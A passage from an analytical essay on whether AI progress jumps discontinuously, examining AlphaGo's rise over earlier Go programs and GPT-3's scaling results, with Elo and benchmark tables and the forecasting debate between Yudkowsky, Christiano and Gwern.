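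The table is also imperfect evidence of a plateau, because organisers chose the handicaps, and a win with four stones doesn't show that the program would have lost with three. Games against amateurs hint at some progress after 2012. In 2014, Zen beat an amateur of about 8 dan with a two-stone handicap. But Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan German amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015 with no handicap. Progress had at least slowed sharply, and Schaeffer and his co-authors, who built Fuego, wrote the same in 2014.

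### Neural networks enter Go

Two groups showed in December 2014 that a convolutional network, the kind behind AlexNet, could play respectable Go with no search. Each trained its network to predict the move a strong human player had made in a given position. The network in Clark and Storkey (2014), *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, predicted 44.4% of the moves in one collection of games. It consistently beat GNU Go, a program from before Monte Carlo tree search, and won a few games against Fuego. The network in Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 55%. It beat GNU Go in 97% of games and matched a tree-search program that simulated two million positions per move. Most of the second group worked at DeepMind or Google and went on to build AlphaGo.

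Facebook had a rival project, darkforest. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained its network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Its accuracy on the next move rose only slightly, to about 57%, but it won far more games. The best version won 73% of games against the open-source program Pachi running a heavy search, compared with 11% for the network by Maddison and colleagues. Without search, it held a 3-dan rank on the Go server KGS. With tree search, it held 5 dan, about level with Zen and Crazy Stone, and came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. The first public version, released in August 2015, had ranked between 1 kyu and 1 dan.

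Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS the same month. The plateau was therefore ending before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

### How AlphaGo worked

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, the program that beat Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo treats the board as a 19-by-19 image and uses two kinds of neural network to guide a tree search. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's makers, was among the paper's 20 authors.

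The policy network gives each legal move a probability. The team first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the KGS Go server, and it learned to predict 57% of their moves. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each batch of games, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day of self-play, the new version beat the original in more than 80% of games.

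The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When first trained on human games, it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result. The team solved this by having the policy network play about 30 million games against itself and training the value network on a single position from each. Its estimates were then nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

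During a game, AlphaGo builds its search tree by repeating a short cycle. From the current position it moves down the tree, each time choosing the move with the highest score:

score = Q + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search favors moves with a high P at first, but this preference fades unless the results are good. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a single fast game played out to the end. It then updates Q and N for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

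AlphaGo's policy network limits the number of moves the search considers, and its value network lets the search stop before the end of the game. A policy network trained only to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

### How big the lead was

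DeepMind ran a tournament among versions of AlphaGo and the best other programs, with five seconds per move, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. In an Elo system, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The paper prints this formula with e instead of 10, but its example, in which a 230-point gap means a 79% chance of winning, is correct only with 10. A 230-point gap is also about one amateur rank on KGS.

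Crazy Stone was the strongest rival, with a rating of 1,929, followed by Zen (1,888), Pachi (1,298), Fuego (1,148) and GNU Go (431). AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on one machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics cards, and 3,140 on many machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 graphics cards. The table shows what these gaps mean in games and includes three other hardware set-ups that DeepMind rated in a separate test at two seconds per move.

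| AlphaGo's hardware | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Expected losses to Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 graphics card | 2,181 | 252 | 1 game in 5 |
| 48 CPUs, 2 graphics cards | 2,738 | 809 | 1 in 106 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 graphics cards | 2,890 | 961 | 1 in 254 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 graphics cards | 3,140 | 1,211 | 1 in 1,066 |
| 1,920 CPUs, 280 graphics cards | 3,168 | 1,239 | 1 in 1,253 |

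In the tournament, AlphaGo on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It is hard to measure the gap from such lopsided results, so the team also gave the rivals a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. The ratings from the same tournament would have predicted 89% and 94%, so the Elo scale seems to exaggerate AlphaGo's lead somewhat. A reasonable estimate of the lead is about four ranks for the single machine and five for the larger system.

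In October 2015, the larger system beat Fan Hui in all five formal games and in three of five faster informal ones. The team used Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 to fix the scale. In March 2016, an improved AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

### Algorithms or hardware

DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016. That day Yudkowsky called it "a break of at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". He took it as a sign that very powerful AI might arrive soon, and as evidence that new algorithms can produce sudden gains in ability even without an AI improving itself.

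Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote soon afterwards that the result was impressive but less sudden than it looked. AlphaGo had far more hardware than any earlier Go program, a large collection of human games, and a team of 15 to 20 people in a field of very small teams. He pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from about 2,200 to over 3,000 Elo points, the difference between amateur and professional play. He wanted to compare AlphaGo with Crazy Stone or Zen19X running on a similar cluster.

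His figures are correct, but most of the gain from added hardware came at the bottom of the range. Going from one graphics card to two raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while going from 8 cards to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 278. With one card, AlphaGo had to run both its networks on the same chip, so the low rating probably reflects a bottleneck more than a general rule about computing power. Even with a single card, AlphaGo was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which had 32 CPUs and more time per move. With two cards, its lead over Crazy Stone was two-thirds as large as the 176-card system's.

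Wedd's list suggests that a cluster would not have helped Crazy Stone as much. In 2008, MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, using a supercomputer with 3,200 cores. Four weeks later, Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap on an eight-core computer, which is nearly the same strength on Wedd's scale. These are single games by different programs, so the comparison is loose, but 400 times as many cores do not seem to have been worth several ranks.

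DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts missing, always on the same machine, so hardware can't explain the differences in rating. The full program was rated 2,890. It was rated 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the fast playouts, and 2,077 without the policy network. Any of these three versions would have been the strongest Go program in the world. The policy network choosing moves on its own, with no search, was rated 1,517.

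This result bears on the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's later claim that AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with earlier AI and yet broke the trend in Go. He argued that its precursors in technique "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". This was largely true of public programs, because darkforest and Zen19X were still several ranks behind. But the "crappier versions" that Christiano's theory predicts were easy to make, and DeepMind made them. The public saw a jump partly because DeepMind had all the intermediate versions and published them together.

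Brundage's point about data is weaker than his point about hardware. Tian and Zhu trained on about 145,000 games from the same public server and predicted human moves as accurately as DeepMind's network did. They lacked a value network, and the 30 million self-play games needed to train one took a great deal of computing. His point about effort is stronger. Two people at Facebook brought darkforest to the level of the best commercial programs within months, so one might well have expected a team ten times larger to go further.

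A proper hardware-adjusted comparison would need ratings for Crazy Stone, Zen19X and darkforest on machines of several sizes, with the same time per move, to show how each program's strength changes with hardware. Machine size would have to be measured in money or electricity, not number of chips, because Crazy Stone used only CPUs and AlphaGo relied on graphics cards. The comparison would also have to include training, since AlphaGo's networks took about a month to train on 50 graphics cards, while a traditional program needed little training. One could use this data to test Christiano's guess about Go strength and spending, but nobody seems to have collected it, and darkforest went offline soon after AlphaGo's announcement.

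### How many years early

Yudkowsky credited the figure of a decade to Silver and colleagues, but they had written that people previously thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. That describes forecasts, and the trend in Go programs' strength has to be measured from their past results.

Wedd's scale allows the same calculation for Go as for AlexNet. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol showed that it played at a level of at least 9 dan, 3.5 ranks above the best earlier results against professionals. The result of the calculation depends on which years count as the prior trend.

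| Years used for the prior trend | Ranks gained per year | AlphaGo's lead in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.5 | 1.6 years behind |
| August 2008 to March 2015 | 0.8 | 3.4 years ahead |
| March 2012 to March 2015 | 0 | no finite answer |

At the 2008 to 2012 pace of progress, Go programs would have reached Lee Sedol's level in 2014, so AlphaGo was late. At the pace of the whole period, they would have reached it a little over three years after AlphaGo did. At the pace of the plateau alone, they would never have reached it.

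The lead is larger when measured by Elo ratings. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 1,211 points, or 5.3 ranks, above Crazy Stone. If Go programs had been improving by 0.8 ranks a year, that lead equals about six years of progress, after subtracting the months since the last record. At 1.5 ranks a year, AlphaGo was exactly on the trend line. The lead equals a decade of progress only if the earlier pace was about half a rank a year or less.

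Yudkowsky's estimate of a decade is right only if the slow years after 2012 were the true trend. There is a case for that, since they were the most recent years and specialists had noticed the slowdown. But neural networks were already improving other programs in 2015, and a record of single games with whole-stone handicaps can't distinguish a standstill from slow progress. Three to six years is the most defensible estimate. A reasonable extrapolation of the faster years would have reached AlphaGo's strength, so AlphaGo fails the test for a robust discontinuity.

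### What people had forecast

*Notch one more for computers* quotes a 1997 New York Times article suggesting that "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Specialists expected it sooner. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, said in 2007 that it might take about ten years, which was almost exactly right. In 2014, a year and a half before a program beat a professional without a handicap, a journalist asked Coulom when that would happen. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

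In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated from past progress and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year off. Brundage notes that if Yamashita had repeated the exercise around 2014, the slowdown would probably have led him to a later date. His forecast came close because he made it during the fast years, and the neural networks that brought programs back to the pace he predicted were not part of the trend he was extending.

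John Tromp, an amateur player, bet $1,000 in 1997 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the 2010 match 4–0, then lost 3–1 to the program Zen in January 2012. This long-range forecast was also off by about a year.

Michael Bowling, who had led development of a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take at most five years. Brundage reported this only after AlphaGo's win, so it is weaker evidence than a published forecast. Brundage also recalled that specialists in game AI had agreed at a meeting about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

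The claim that experts expected at least another decade has little evidence behind it. Nobody had surveyed the field, and Silver and colleagues cite three works for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two were already more than ten years old by 2015, and the third is the magazine article that quoted Coulom.

Many researchers were surprised by AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions the day after the win was announced. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", and Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected AI to master Go in the next decade. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was more cautious about the win because the world's best players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui, but he would not predict that humans would stay ahead for much longer. AlphaGo's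 match against Lee Sedol began six weeks later.

### Progress after the match

DeepMind kept improving the program. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four versions on a single scale and listed the hardware each used to play. The later versions played on TPUs, Google's own neural-network chips. Master combined a new network design with human games. Zero, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself.

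| Version | Notable result | Elo rating | Hardware used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics cards |
| Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| Zero | beat Master 89–11 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Between October 2015 and January 2017, AlphaGo's rating rose by about 1,700 points, or roughly 1,400 a year. In the decade before, Go programs had gained between 200 and 350 points a year, if a rank is worth 230 points. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using a twelfth as many TPUs. Without any search, Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the whole AlphaGo system that beat Fan Hui. The gains clearly did not come from using more hardware during play, although training Master and Zero took far more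 computing power.

Ratings based on games between versions of the same program may exaggerate its progress. In the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock* (2016), players objected to DeepMind's first strength comparisons. One argued that a program much stronger than a 9-dan professional would not have lost a game to Lee Sedol. Another questioned the significance of a win over the older version with a four-stone handicap, since programs may play handicap games poorly. Results against people remove some of this doubt. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of a match.

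Programs outside DeepMind also began improving faster, on ordinary hardware. The progress shows in the results of Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9-dan professional who played programs for years. In 2012 he lost to Zen after giving it a four-stone handicap. In July 2016 he lost when he gave it three stones and won when he gave it two. In late 2016 Zen, running on one computer with four graphics cards, took one game of three from Cho Chikun without a handicap. In July 2017 Zen beat Chou twice with no handicap, and so did a Taiwanese program, CGI. Several teams thus moved from a four-stone handicap to even games within about two years, after almost no progress between 2012 and 2015. The faster improvement after 2015 is much clearer than the size of AlphaGo's first jump.

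Go programs had begun to win nearly all their games against people, so further progress would soon have to be measured by ratings from games between programs. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, plotted the best rating on a server where Go programs play each other. On the full board, it rose slowly from 2006 to 2012 and then jumped in 2016, when deep learning arrived. The server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so part of that jump is unrecorded progress from those years. On the 9-by-9 board, where programs were already as good as the best professionals in 2014, Yamashita found that improvement had been very hard to achieve.

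## GPT-3 and few-shot learning, 2020

Language models predict the next word of a text. Their progress is harder to rank than that of Go programs, which either win or lose, because it has several measures that need not move together. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, and whether it broke a trend depends on the measure. Its prediction accuracy was close to what OpenAI researchers had projected. Scores on some tasks rose steadily with the size of the model, while others went from almost nothing to good from one model size to the next. People were later most impressed that they could give GPT-3 a new task by typing a few lines, an ability nobody had tracked before.

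### Learning from the prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted such a model to a job by fine-tuning it. They continued its training on thousands of labelled examples, which changed its weights. In few-shot learning the examples go into the prompt instead, and the weights stay as they are. A user might type:

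> bread = pain, milk = lait, apple =

A good model continues with "pomme". The prompt includes no mention of French or translation, so the model has to infer the task from two examples.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. It typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples of a task, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. It also tested the model with one example, and with no examples, only an instruction (zero-shot).

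GPT-2, OpenAI's model from February 2019, could already do a little of this. It correctly answered 4% of the questions in a test called Natural Questions. GPT-3 answered 14.6% with only an instruction and 29.9% with examples in the prompt. The best model trained specifically to answer such questions from memory answered 36.6%.

GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 mainly in size. Both are transformers, neural networks that predict each token by weighing the tokens before it, and GPT-3 changed the design only slightly. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The largest comparable model in February 2020, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on much more text, most of it from a filtered collection of web pages.

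The largest models had already grown from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, a 170-fold increase in some 20 months. At that pace the next tenfold increase would have taken about nine months. GPT-3 arrived after three and a half, so its size was about half a year ahead of the trend. Other groups did not follow quickly. In late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, no comparable model had passed even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern Branwen.

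### The loss that OpenAI had extrapolated

Training a language model means reducing its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that really came next)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the right token a probability of one in ten, its loss would be 2.3 and its perplexity 10.

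Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss depends on scale. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and many of them also worked on GPT-3. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For a model that divides its computing power C well between size and training, they estimated:

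loss = (310,000,000 ÷ C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 11%.

GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, and the formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that amount of computation. Brown and colleagues fitted a curve to their own family of models, and Gwern used it to estimate GPT-3's loss at about 1.73. The two figures agree within 2% partly by luck, because the two groups of models were trained on different mixtures of text and the formula assumes ideal training settings. Even so, the forecast clearly held. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude of computing power and found at most a slight departure from it.

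Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out where their trend should fail. Their recipe puts most extra computing power into a larger model and increases the amount of text slowly. A model that sees too little text starts to overfit, which limits how low its loss can go, and that limit falls more slowly than the trend. They estimated that the two would meet at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, but warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 was already within that range, and the curve had not bent.

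In absolute terms, GPT-3 was only modestly better than GPT-2 at predicting text. GPT-2 had a loss of 2.3 (a perplexity of about 10) on web text like its training data, and GPT-3 had a loss of 1.73 (a perplexity of about 5.6). The loss fell by roughly a quarter, although the test texts were not identical.

### Penn Treebank

The scaling curve relates loss to computing power, so estimating how many years early GPT-3 was requires a record of loss over time. The Penn Treebank has long been a standard test of language models. Its texts predate the modern internet, which makes it a cleaner test than newer collections, much of whose material was in GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues report a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Treebank, against 35.8 for GPT-2, the previous best for a model not trained on Treebank text.

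In late 2021 a forecaster sympathetic to Christiano's gradualist view plotted the Penn Treebank results by date. GPT-3's result was visibly below the trend line, and the forecaster judged that ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another one or two years.

Perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a drop of 0.56 in its natural logarithm, in the roughly 15 months after GPT-2. If GPT-2 held the previous record, a lead of one to two years means that perplexity had been falling by 16 to 22% a year. For GPT-3 to count as a ten-year discontinuity, perplexity would have to have been falling by only about 5% a year. The estimate of one to two years is a judgement more than a measurement, because the chart mixes models that prepared for the test in different ways. But it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion that, on this measure, GPT-3 was a small discontinuity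 and far from a robust one.

### Scores by model size

Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They trained all eight models on the same number of tokens, so comparing them shows which abilities grew gradually with size.

The table covers six tests, all with examples in the prompt. In LAMBADA the model supplies the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. In TriviaQA it answers trivia questions from memory. The SuperGLUE score is an average over eight tests of language understanding. In the symbol test the model recovers a word that has random characters inserted between its letters. The two arithmetic tests have 2,000 problems each, and only exact answers count as correct. The last two columns show how many points the score gained each time the model doubled in size.

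| Test (score in %) | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Gain per doubling, 2.7 to 13 billion | Gain per doubling, 13 to 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 78.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| SuperGLUE | 64.3 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Removing symbols | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
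| Two-digit addition | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 1.2 | 5.9 |

The last step in size, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, is nearly four doublings, while no earlier step was more than one and a half. Much of GPT-3's apparent leap comes from this gap in the series. Scores on LAMBADA, TriviaQA and SuperGLUE rose at most slightly faster per doubling than before. Someone with the smaller models' scores could have predicted GPT-3's SuperGLUE result to within a few points. On TriviaQA, a straight line from the smaller models gives about 83%, but GPT-3 scored 71%.

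Arithmetic scores followed a different pattern. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% when the model doubled in size from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. Multiplication barely improved up to 13 billion, then rose almost five times as fast per doubling. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion model got less than 10% of problems right, while GPT-3 got 80%. Each test had 2,000 problems, so chance accounts for a point or two at most. GPT-3 had not memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit sums and found only 17, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

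The scoring rule exaggerates the jump because it counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right one time in eight. At 90% per digit, this rises to 73%. A steady gain in accuracy per digit therefore produces a steep rise in the score. But this explains only part of the result. Even if we treat two-digit sums as needing just two correct digits, accuracy per digit would have gone from about 34% to 74% with a single doubling of model size.

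Other abilities never developed. GPT-3 could remove stray symbols from a word about two-thirds of the time but could almost never read a word spelled backwards. On a SuperGLUE test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49%, no better than guessing.

### LAMBADA and the case against scaling

In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best model, from Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, had raised the top score on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues responded by reporting that GPT-3 scored 86.4%, more than 18 points above Turing-NLG's 68.0%.

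The comparison overstates the effect of GPT-3's size. A 2.7-billion-parameter version, six times smaller than Turing-NLG, scored 67.1% when given only the passage and 78.1% when the prompt also contained examples. The examples showed that a single word should fill the blank, which a plain language model cannot infer from the passage alone. Full-size GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples. Extending the disappointing trend of 1.5 points per doubling to GPT-3's size gives 73%, so scaling beat the trend by about three points. Adding examples to the prompt contributed the remaining ten.

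How many years GPT-3 was ahead of the trend also depends on whether it was given examples. Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG appeared about five months apart, and the difference between their scores implies that the record was rising by about 3.6 points a year. At that rate, GPT-3 was two years ahead without examples and nearly five years ahead with them. This trend is as unreliable as the one before AlexNet, because both rest on only two data points, but the two-year estimate agrees with the Penn Treebank chart.

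### Why a smooth loss can hide uneven abilities

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a huge body of text, and most tokens depend on simple things like spelling and common phrases. Gwern gives the example of a model that learns to match "he" and "she" to the right person in a story. Readers would notice the improvement at once, but it lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with picking the pronoun at random. Skills such as reasoning or arithmetic matter for still fewer tokens, so each can appear quite suddenly without visibly changing the loss curve.

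Kaplan and colleagues had a forecast of GPT-3's loss but not of its abilities, and they acknowledged this limit. In January 2020 they wrote that smooth improvements in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared the loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly without indicating which technologies will appear next. They also said that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better results on useful tasks.

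### Use without retraining

The important change for people who tried GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 was that they could apply it to a new task themselves. With earlier models, a company that wanted to sort customer complaints had to collect labelled examples and fine-tune a model on them. With GPT-3, a person could write a few examples in the prompt and see at once whether the model could do the task.

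No series of earlier measurements exists for few-shot learning, so AI Impacts' formula cannot measure the size of the change. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to outperform a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, on SuperGLUE as a whole. The BERT model had trained on 125,000 labelled examples, so GPT-3 needed much less work for a new task, though the best fine-tuned model still scored 89.0% to GPT-3's 71.8%. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 points with no training for the task and GPT-3 scored 81.5, but one earlier score is not enough to calculate a rate of progress.

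The quality of GPT-3's writing, which caught many people's attention, can be compared with that of smaller models. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to tell real short news articles from generated ones. Participants were right 76% of the time against the smallest model, 62% against the 1.3-billion and 2.7-billion-parameter models, 55% against the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% against GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell a little unevenly but without a sudden drop, so at least one of the things that made GPT-3 feel like a break had improved gradually with model size.

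### The first reactions

Many researchers were unimpressed at first. Within days, nostalgebraist, a blogger who had written extensively about GPT-2 and used it to run a Tumblr bot, posted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The blogger called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and objected to the name, arguing that GPT-2 had already shown that enlarging a transformer works and that everybody knew it by 2020.

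In the post, nostalgebraist also questioned whether the model learned much from its examples, and did not see why anyone should need 50 solved sums to understand that the task is addition. On SuperGLUE, the score improved with the first example and then stayed nearly flat as Brown and colleagues added more. One small experiment did impress nostalgebraist. In it, GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word and used the word sensibly in a sentence. Earlier models had struggled with such tasks, but Brown and colleagues ran only a handful of trials.

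The blogger was an enthusiast, which makes this reaction more useful than a sceptic's. Someone who already took the power of large language models for granted found a larger one unsurprising. In the comments, the blogger accepted that better predictions and scores were to be expected, but thought people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompts as a practical tool. This forecast was poor, since most people now use language models by typing instructions to them.

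Readers disagreed about what the graphs showed. One commenter listed eight tasks on which the score had been flat or noisy in small models and then rose sharply. The blogger looked again and saw noise. The commenter was plainly right about arithmetic, but the blogger had a point on several other tasks. Scores on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, vary between 47% and 61% across the seven smaller models, with no clear direction until the last few.

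Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the consensus in May 2020 was disappointment, but that half a year later, after people had tried GPT-3 and its paper had won a best-paper award, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. Gwern may have enjoyed being proved right, but the account fits the dated post.

### Forecasts from before May 2020

The clearest forecast on record is the loss curve of Kaplan and colleagues, which proved correct. They added that their results "strongly suggest" larger models would keep performing better. Bisk and colleagues expected the opposite, and GPT-3 was evidence against their view, at least on the test they had chosen. OpenAI also showed that it expected a return from scaling by paying to build a model ten times larger than any rival's.

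There is much less on specific abilities. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that these abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." That answer was based on one well-read person's knowledge, not a systematic search. Gwern does credit the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1998 that computers cheap enough for human-level AI research would arrive in the 2020s, but the abilities of a model with 175 billion parameters can't be inferred from a date for the hardware.

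Gwern had also been wrong. The results of models such as Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG seemed to show the gains from scaling starting to diminish, and Gwern had expected that further growth might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its results showed no such decline.

### The argument about extrapolation

The Penn Treebank chart started the fullest dispute over GPT-3, which took place in November 2021 after MIRI published the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The chart's maker thought that OpenAI had spent heavily to get about two years ahead of everyone else, and that a competent observer in 2018 could have foreseen a model with roughly GPT-3's scores.

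Gwern replied that perplexity was the wrong thing to predict, because nobody outside information theory cares about it for its own sake and nobody knew which abilities came with which value. Gwern imagined asking a forecaster whose trend line predicted perplexity perfectly at what perplexity a model can break into computers, at what size few-shot learning appears, and how much money the next small improvement will earn. The forecaster can't answer any of these questions and can only offer to extend the line a bit further.

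Gwern also argued that a long, smooth trend is a stack of S-curves. Progress with a single method is usually slow, then fast, and then levels off, so the trend continues only if a new method arrives when the old one is used up. By 2021, Go programs that relied only on tree search and random games still could not match human champions, and support vector machines, a classification method popular before deep learning, had not gone on to solve ImageNet. Saying that AlphaGo merely continued the trend therefore leaves out the new method that allowed it to continue. In Gwern's view, GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the curve for enlarging transformers had not yet levelled off, although most people who had dismissed simple scaling thought it would.

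Gwern described the loss curve the same way, saying it looks smooth because it adds up hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each with its own plateau and burst of progress.

The slowdown in Go before AlphaGo and the lack of progress among AlexNet's rivals both support much of this argument. Someone extending either trend needed some reason to expect a new method. The argument fits GPT-3 less well, because GPT-3 did not depend on a new method. OpenAI enlarged a 2018 design, and Kaplan and colleagues had already given a quantitative reason to think that such models would keep improving with scale.

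The gradualists argued that GPT-3 had vindicated them, because the trend had held and it was the pessimists who had expected it to break. They also argued that Gwern's complaint about perplexity did not apply to benchmarks, which people can extrapolate directly. Google's work on its chatbot Meena had found a nearly linear relation between perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged its replies to be. They added that no one on Christiano's side had written that few-shot learning or arithmetic was impossible at this scale, so GPT-3 had not proved any of their forecasts wrong.

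Gwern's 2020 essay supports the case for benchmarks. Gwern estimated from the graphs that models would solve tests like WinoGrande, in which a model works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, by the time they reached about 10 trillion parameters. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on that test, and its 13-billion-parameter version scored 70.0%. Extending the line through those two scores to 10 trillion parameters gives about 90%, compared with 94% for people. The imaginary forecaster could not supply this kind of forecast.

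The gradualists accepted that revenue from a model people can use without retraining had gone from nothing to something, but said this happens with every product that reaches the market. They expected the revenue to grow smoothly from then on. They conceded that arithmetic was a real discontinuity, but thought such cases would be harder to find than smooth ones. They found it a bit suspicious that the supposedly discontinuous abilities were always the ones that were hard to measure.

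Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He was worried about milestones, and argued that a smooth trend line is little help to someone who does not know in advance which point on it matters. Christiano replied that he was happy to make predictions about revenue, jobs or any benchmark, and challenged Yudkowsky to propose something measurable. Yudkowsky said the right milestones were much easier to name in hindsight.

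"No forecast was falsified" is true but a weak defence, because the arrival of few-shot learning does not support a view that made no forecast about it. Gwern pressed this point by asking for the name of anyone who had written in 2018 that GPT-2's abilities would appear at about 1.5 billion parameters and few-shot learning at some larger size. The chart's maker could not name anyone and replied that this was a far more specific demand than predicting GPT-3's approximate scores.

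Extrapolating from smaller models worked for the loss. It would also have given usable answers for TriviaQA, SuperGLUE and WinoGrande, though almost nobody outside OpenAI had the smaller models' scores before May 2020. It would have failed badly for multiplication. For addition, the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 56% would have been a strong hint of what was coming, but the abrupt part of the rise had already begun by then. OpenAI moved from 13 to 175 billion parameters in one step, so the whole of a steep S-curve could fit between two models. Performance can improve gradually with size and still change suddenly from one release to the next, and a developer who makes large steps in size will see more of these sudden changes.

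### Predicting abilities since GPT-3

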